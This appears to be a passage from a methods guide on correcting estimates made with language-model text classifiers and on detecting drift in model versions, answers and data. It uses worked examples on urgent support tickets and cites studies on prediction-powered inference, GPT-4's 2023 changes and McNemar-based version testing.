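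Here f is the classifier's label and y the gold label, each 1 for "urgent" and 0 otherwise. The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N)

Of the 1,000 labelled tickets in the first section, 100 were urgent and the classifier flagged 125, so it overcounts by 2.5 percentage points. If it flags 12.9% of another 20,000 tickets, the corrected estimate of the urgent share is 12.9 − 2.5 = 10.4%, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. The human labels alone give 10.0%, with a margin of 1.9 points. Reaching 1.6 points with human labels alone would take about 1,290 of them, so adding the classifier's labels reduces the margin about as much as adding 290 human labels would.

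*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a tuned version, which multiplies f by a factor λ wherever it appears. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the classifier. The best λ for these tickets is about 0.59, which lowers the margin to 1.4 points. The table shows how many human labels alone would give the same precision as 1,000 human labels combined with the classifier's answers on 20,000 other tickets.

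| True share of urgent tickets | Original method | Tuned method |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,900 | 2,210 |
| 10% | 1,290 | 1,790 |
| 1% | 190 | 1,110 |

At 1% prevalence, the original method is much worse than ignoring the classifier, because the classifier's false alarms add more noise than its labels remove. The tuned method is never worse than ignoring the classifier if λ is well chosen, but here it adds only about 11% to the effective sample size. With very many unlabelled texts, the tuned method's effective sample size approaches n / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the classifier's labels and the gold labels. r is 0.68 at 10% prevalence but only 0.32 at 1%.

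According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), using the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers can help, because rounding 0.45 down to "no" discards information. Decision models already return these probabilities.

The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled texts are random draws from the same population, and that nobody used the labelled ones to build the classifier. The company therefore can't use the 100 tickets it wrote its prompt with to calculate the correction. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, the method doesn't assume that error rates from an earlier sample still apply. If a classifier flags nothing, as in *Catching One in Five*, the estimate is the average of the human labels.

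Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on seven scientific problems. It needed 189 human labels to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 without the image classifier. A study of protein structure needed 316 labels instead of 799, and one of health insurance needed 5,569 instead of 6,653. Treating the predictions as correct gave a confidence interval that missed the true value in every case. The seven problems used good predictors, but none was a language model sorting texts, so the results don't show how much a zero-shot classifier would usually help.

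### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, designed a similar correction for regressions on text labels. It also works when some texts are more likely than others to get a human label. It has four steps:

1. Draw texts for human labelling at random, where each text has a known probability π of being drawn. It can differ between texts but must never be zero.
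2. Train a small model to predict the gold label from the classifier's label and other information about the text. Each text's prediction comes from a model that did not train on that text.
3. Compute a corrected value for each text. For an unlabelled text, this is the prediction. For a labelled one, it is prediction + (gold label − prediction) / π.
4. Use the corrected values in place of labels when computing the average or running the regression.

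In the earlier stratified sample, staff labelled 200 of the 8,400 tickets that had a low probability of being urgent, so π is 1/42. Suppose the prediction for each of these tickets is 0.01. An unlabelled ticket keeps the value 0.01, while a labelled ticket that is not urgent gets 0.01 − 42 × 0.01 = −0.41.

A value of −0.41 makes sense only as part of the sum over the band. If none of the 200 labelled tickets is urgent, the 8,200 unlabelled tickets add up to 82 and the labelled ones to −82, so the estimate for the band is zero urgent tickets. If one of the 200 is urgent, the estimate rises to 42. The correction is right on average, but it can depend heavily on one or two labels when π is small.

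If every text has the same probability π of being chosen for human labeling and the prediction is just the classifier's own label, the average is almost the same as in the original prediction-powered method. The additional flexibility depends on knowing π, and a researcher who labels whichever texts look interesting doesn't know it. For next month's tickets, π is zero because they can't be in this month's sample. The method also treats the human labels as correct and covers only regressions in which the text label is the outcome.

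Egami and colleagues tested it on 17 of the datasets from Ziems and colleagues, using 100 human labels per dataset and an older language model, Flan-UL2. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error), in percentage points, in the estimated share of a category.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Model labels only | Human labels only | Both, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
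| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Empathy | 39.8% | 24.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

On misinformation, adding the model's labels made the 100 human labels about as informative as 135. On toxicity and empathy, the model's labels added almost nothing, but the correction kept their very large errors out of the result. On emotion, the model's labels alone had the smallest error, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the true share only 67% of the time. A researcher would also not have known in advance that emotion was the task where these labels would do well.

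### When human labels alone do as well

In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared the two corrections with human labels alone. They ran regressions on four datasets, using labels from BERT and three language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, prediction-powered inference was somewhat better than human labels alone, and design-based supervised learning was much better. But on a misinformation dataset, design-based supervised learning did worse than both prediction-powered inference and human labels alone at every sample size. The researchers could not find the reason, and agreement between the model and the experts did not predict the poor performance. The corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels.

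*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that the tuned prediction-powered method gave only a marginal gain on a task where people and a language model chose between two answers. The model's preferences were weakly correlated with people's. A version that first learned where the two tend to agree, and used the model's preferences mainly there, did better.

Baumann and colleagues report the results least favourable to the corrections. Adding 100 or 1,000 human labels to the model's labels without a correction left false positives at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels alone reduced them to about 10%. Design-based supervised learning also reduced them, as did a related method that sends human labellers the texts where model errors are expected. But these corrections missed real effects far more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points.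 With 1,000 human labels, using them alone gave the best balance between false positives and missed effects, with an overall risk of about 20%.

A low rate of false positives is easy to achieve with 100 labels, because a sample that small rarely produces a significant result. The result for 1,000 labels is stronger evidence, but many of the datasets were small. None had more than about 10,000 texts, and human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset, leaving few texts where a classifier could add information. A study with a million texts and 1,000 human labels has more to gain from a correction.

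Researchers can estimate that gain before they pay for all the labels. They can use a pilot sample to roughly estimate the correlation between the classifier's labels and the human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating from such information how many human labels a study needs. If the classifier's labels are uninformative, the study needs as many human labels as it would without a classifier.

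## Drift in models and in data

A labelled sample measures how accurate a classifier was with one version of the model and on the texts of one period. A company that validated its ticket classifier in January may find in June that it makes more mistakes, although nobody has touched the instruction. There are four common reasons:

- The vendor changes or retires the model. The old version sent "I can't log in" to the technical team, and the new one sends it to billing.
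- Identical requests get different answers. A ticket with probabilities of 0.49 for billing and 0.48 for technical goes to billing on Monday and would go to technical on Tuesday.
- The incoming texts change. The company starts selling in Brazil, and a fifth of its tickets now arrive in Portuguese.
- The meaning of a category moves. A new contract promises a same-day answer about double charges, so these tickets now count as urgent.

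The last two are the covariate and concept shifts that also occur between a benchmark and a user's queue, but here they occur over time within one queue.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known evidence that models change is now mainly of historical interest. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. One task was a yes-or-no classification of whether a number is prime. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

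The first version of the paper tested only primes, and GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many press articles reported the drop, including Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical article, added a test on 500 composite numbers. The March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. The model's usual guess had changed, which looked like a collapse in accuracy because every number in the original test was prime.

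This criticism applies only partly to the later, balanced test. If the March version again recognised nearly all the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to reach 84%, so it wasn't always answering "prime". The critics had removed easy-to-spot composites with small factors, such as even numbers, which probably explains the different results. The June version did call 98.7% of the numbers composite, so its 51.1% accuracy mostly reflects the share of composites in the test.

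The critics also objected to the scoring of computer code. Chen and colleagues had counted a program as correct only if it ran exactly as the model returned it, and by that measure GPT-4 fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which would have broken any software that ran the code unedited. With the marks removed, the June version scored 70%, so the code itself had improved.

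A classifier that writes its answer as text can also break when the model's output format changes. When told to answer "[yes]" or "[no]", GPT-4 followed the format 99.5% of the time in March but 0.5% in June, because by then it capitalized the first letter. A program that searches for the lower-case word would miss almost all of the June answers.

A model's answers can also change much more than its accuracy does. On medical exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by less than a point, but 27.9% of its answers changed. To see how many answers change by chance, Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

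Both versions were available at the same time under separate dated names. The study therefore shows what can happen when a user switches to a new version, but it is not evidence that OpenAI changed a version after releasing it.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Vendors often offer a model under a dated name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", and a general name that they can switch to newer versions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 run under the same API name in August and October 2025. In August, harmful behaviours in long conversations outnumbered helpful ones by roughly ten to one, and in October the balance had reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, so part of the difference could come from the set-up, but ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same both times.

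Chat apps give users even less control. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, sent the same rating tasks to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Three changes in the services shifted the ratings:

- Mistral's app renamed an option on 27 September. From that day on, the chatbot's average confidence in its ratings of presidential actions was about 2.9 on a five-point scale, down from 4.1, and the ratings were milder.
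- Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cut-off on six days. On those days it rated the effects of proposed reforms as smaller.
- Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days within one week. The share of presidential actions that it scored as having no effect, normally at most 2.5%, rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at another. The interface and the model's description of itself stayed the same.

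Most ratings stayed close to their usual values, and Vasilyev considers the judgements robust overall. The timing of checks still matters, because a check on the first of each month would have missed the Opus episode.

API users are better protected, but not completely. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve particular models) every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring windows of 24 requests and counted only jumps far outside the usual range.

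They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of nearly one per endpoint per year. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where about six would be expected at the average rate. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models. Open weights therefore guarantee a company a stable classifier only if it runs the model itself.

No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes, and one was probably only a change in how text was split into tokens. The method can't show whether a change would affect a classifier's labels, but it can detect a single step of extra training. A year of hourly checks costs about $0.14, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a set of exam questions. Only 23% of the endpoints on a large marketplace returned the probabilities the method needs, but decision models always return some probabilities. A company could send Jev a few borderline tickets every hour and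 track their probabilities, although rounding to 0.01 would hide small changes.

### What a new version does to the labels

A new model version can be as accurate as the old one and still change the results. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) rescored GPT-4o's published ratings against those of the Varieties of Democracy experts, then gave the same prompt to GPT-6 Luna. Both models' agreement with the experts was 0.63, but GPT-4o's ratings were on average 0.28 below the experts' and Luna's were 0.09 below. If a research team switched from GPT-4o to Luna halfway through a time series, the average rating would rise by 0.19 even if no country had changed.

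Such shifts can also affect only some topics. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) sent one prompt to three successive versions of GPT-3.5, and the ratings changed significantly for some statements, including ones about illegal immigration, but not for others. A check that covers only a few of a classifier's categories may therefore miss a change in the rest.

### When the same request gets a different answer

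Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Setting it to zero removes this deliberate randomness, but some variation remains. A server processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests affects how the hardware rounds its calculations. A repeated request may also go to a different type of processor. If two options have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny difference can change the label.

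When Šuppa and Kopčan sent identical requests to Jev twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed, or 2.7%, almost all of them at low confidence. In the earlier test, 4 of 510 labels changed, or 0.8%. The rate probably depends mostly on how many texts lie close to the border between two categories.

How often labels change between runs also depends on the model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested several open models ten times each on the same political science texts. Labels changed more often in the studies that human coders found difficult, but Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B were much less stable than the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Some models gave unstable labels more often on texts that divided the human coders, but both Gemma models and several others showed no clear difference, so a stable label doesn't mean that a text is clear.

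Random changes near a border mostly cancel out, so they barely affect accuracy on a large set. They matter more when a customer asks why two identical complaints went to different teams, or when a researcher tries to reproduce a table. Saving every answer makes the table reproducible. Deußer and colleagues published all of their Jev responses, which other researchers can also compare with those of later versions.

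### Newer texts and revised categories

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated items, with tasks that included classifying patents, scientific papers and software vulnerabilities. Accuracy rose with the year of the texts in some cases and fell in others. Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, did worse on newer texts when predicting scientific citations but better when answering questions about the news.

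The older a test result was, the worse it predicted accuracy in the next period. Using only the latest year's result, instead of the average of all earlier years, reduced the prediction error by about a third. These comparisons can't show why. Newer texts may be harder, or the models may have seen more of the older ones in training. Some category schemes, such as patent codes and medical subject headings, also change regularly, so the right label for the same text can depend on the year.

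New texts are especially hard to classify when the answer depends on recalling training data, so a frozen model gets worse at such tasks as new texts appear. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that check whether a reference in a paper is real. In the test on recent papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash, relying on memory, flagged about 60% of genuine references as fake. A later training cut-off did not reliably solve this, because a model may be unable to recall a paper that was in its training data.

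The people or programs that write the texts can also change. A tool that screens scientific papers for AI-assisted writing has to handle text from each new generation of language models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) studied this problem with 23 model versions.

Trained classifiers give an idea of how quickly accuracy can fall. In *Drift Happens* (2026), five models that sorted scientific papers lost only 2.5% to 2.8% of their performance on later papers. But *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports accuracy drops of up to 23.4% on social media posts about COVID-19. Drift may affect zero-shot classifiers differently, since they haven't learned from labelled examples from a single period, but sudden events are a greater risk than slow change for them too.

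### Four checks

No single check detects every kind of drift. The table shows how four of them complement each other.

| Check | Changed model | Unstable answers | New kinds of text | Moved meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the version | Prevents most changes | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Re-score a fixed labelled set | Detects | Detects if run twice | Misses | Misses |
| Watch label shares and confidence | Detects large changes | Mostly misses | Often detects | Misses |
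| Label a fresh sample | Detects, but not the cause | Mostly misses | Detects | Detects if labellers use the new rules |

Pinning means requesting a dated model version instead of a general name. The company should also save the version and the prompt with every label, as Fang and colleagues advise. Providers eventually retire pinned versions, although some last for years. According to its critics, OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months in 2023, but GPT-4's June 2023 version was still available in September 2026.

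Researchers can prepare for a model's withdrawal by keeping a second classifier that nobody can withdraw. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 for its main results, then repeated the analysis with an open model trained for the task. The open model's macro-F1 was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4.1, in slightly different tests. The open model made the study easier to reproduce, but its extra errors made differences between countries look smaller.

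### A test on 500 fixed tickets

Before accepting a new version, the company can run it on labelled tickets that it has already scored with the old one. Suppose there are 500 of them:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 420 | 30 | 450 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Total | 432 | 68 | 500 |

Accuracy falls from 90.0% to 86.4%, or by 3.6 points. McNemar's test checks whether this could be chance. It ignores the 458 tickets on which both versions were right or both were wrong. If the versions were equally accurate, the other 42 should split about evenly between the two directions. The test statistic is

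(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 = 7.7

This gives a p-value of about 0.005 under a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, or 0.008 by an exact calculation. The new version is therefore very probably worse on tickets like these, and the 95% interval for the fall is 1.1 to 6.1 points.

Using the same tickets for both versions makes the test much more sensitive. If the same two scores came from separate samples of 500 tickets, the p-value would be about 0.08, because one sample might happen to contain harder tickets. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses paired comparisons for this reason and adds a null test, which compares a model with itself. The company can run a null test by using the old version to label the tickets twice. At Jev's rate of 2.7%, about 14 of the 500 labels would differ between the two runs, with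 no strong tendency for the changes to make labels right or wrong.

The null test has to be run while the old model version is still available. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which used language models to label grant descriptions, repeated its labelling once at a later date and notes that a single repeat can't distinguish a changed model from ordinary variation.

McNemar's test only detects a change in overall accuracy. If 21 tickets had gone from right to wrong and 21 from wrong to right, accuracy would be the same and the p-value would be 1, but the new version might still miss more of the urgent tickets. The company should therefore count the changes separately for each category and read the 30 new mistakes. If the classifier uses a threshold, a new one is also worth trying before the company rejects the new version.

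Very small test sets can detect only large drops in accuracy. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) sensibly proposes that organisations test every update against written requirements before accepting it, but its trial used only 25 prompts on several Claude models. With 25 prompts, the smallest drop that would be significant at the 5% level in an exact McNemar test is 24 percentage points, which requires six answers to go from right to wrong and none to go the other way.

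### False alarms from unlabelled tickets

Tracking the share of tickets in each category takes little work because it needs no labels, but that share depends on both the tickets and the classifier. The table shows the classifier from the urgency example in a normal week and in two others.

| | Normal week | More urgent tickets | Worse classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 10% | 20% | 10% |
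| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 13.3% |
| Flagged | 12.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 64% | 80% | 40% |

With 1,000 tickets a week, a rise in the flagged share from 12.5% to 20% is about seven standard errors, so any reasonable alarm would go off. In the middle column, the alarm is false. More tickets are urgent, perhaps because of an outage, but the classifier makes the same share of errors on urgent and ordinary tickets as before, and its flags are more often right. In the last column, the alarm reflects a real problem. The flagged share is the same in both columns, so the company has to label some tickets to tell the two cases apart. Of 50 flagged tickets, about 40 would be urgent in the middle column and about 20 in the last.

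Average confidence has the same weakness. If the classifier usually gives urgent tickets lower confidence scores, its average confidence falls when more of them arrive, even if its accuracy on each kind of ticket has not changed.

Real drift can also leave the shares unchanged. If recall fell to 60% while the false-alarm rate rose to 7.2%, the classifier would still flag 12.5% of tickets, but only 48% of the flags would be right. As with any concept shift, no one can tell from unlabelled tickets that double charges have become urgent under the new contract.

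When the share of texts given a label jumps, comparing the classifier with other models can help show whether the classifier caused the jump. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of chats that GPT-4.1-mini labelled political rose by 3.6 percentage points at a cut-off date. The researchers checked whether the classifier had started to disagree more with the consensus of two other models or had become less confident. They also repeated the analysis with labels from Claude Haiku 4.5. These checks made a labelling error a less plausible explanation, unless all the models shared the error.

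### Fresh labels

Of the four checks, only a fresh random sample labelled under the current rules can reveal a change in meaning. The labellers need to know about the new contract, and whoever changes the rule should also correct the affected labels in the fixed set.

With 200 labels a month and an accuracy of about 90%, a fall of less than 6 points from one month to the next could easily be chance. A company that runs a separate test every month at the 5% level also has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Combining several months and giving the recent ones more weight is better. In the monthly data of Thomas and colleagues, simple methods of this kind predicted the next month's accuracy better than the latest month alone.

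A fixed schedule is also too slow to catch sudden changes. The company should label an extra sample whenever it changes the model or the prompt, enters a new market, revises a rule or sees an unexplained jump in the share of items given a particular label.
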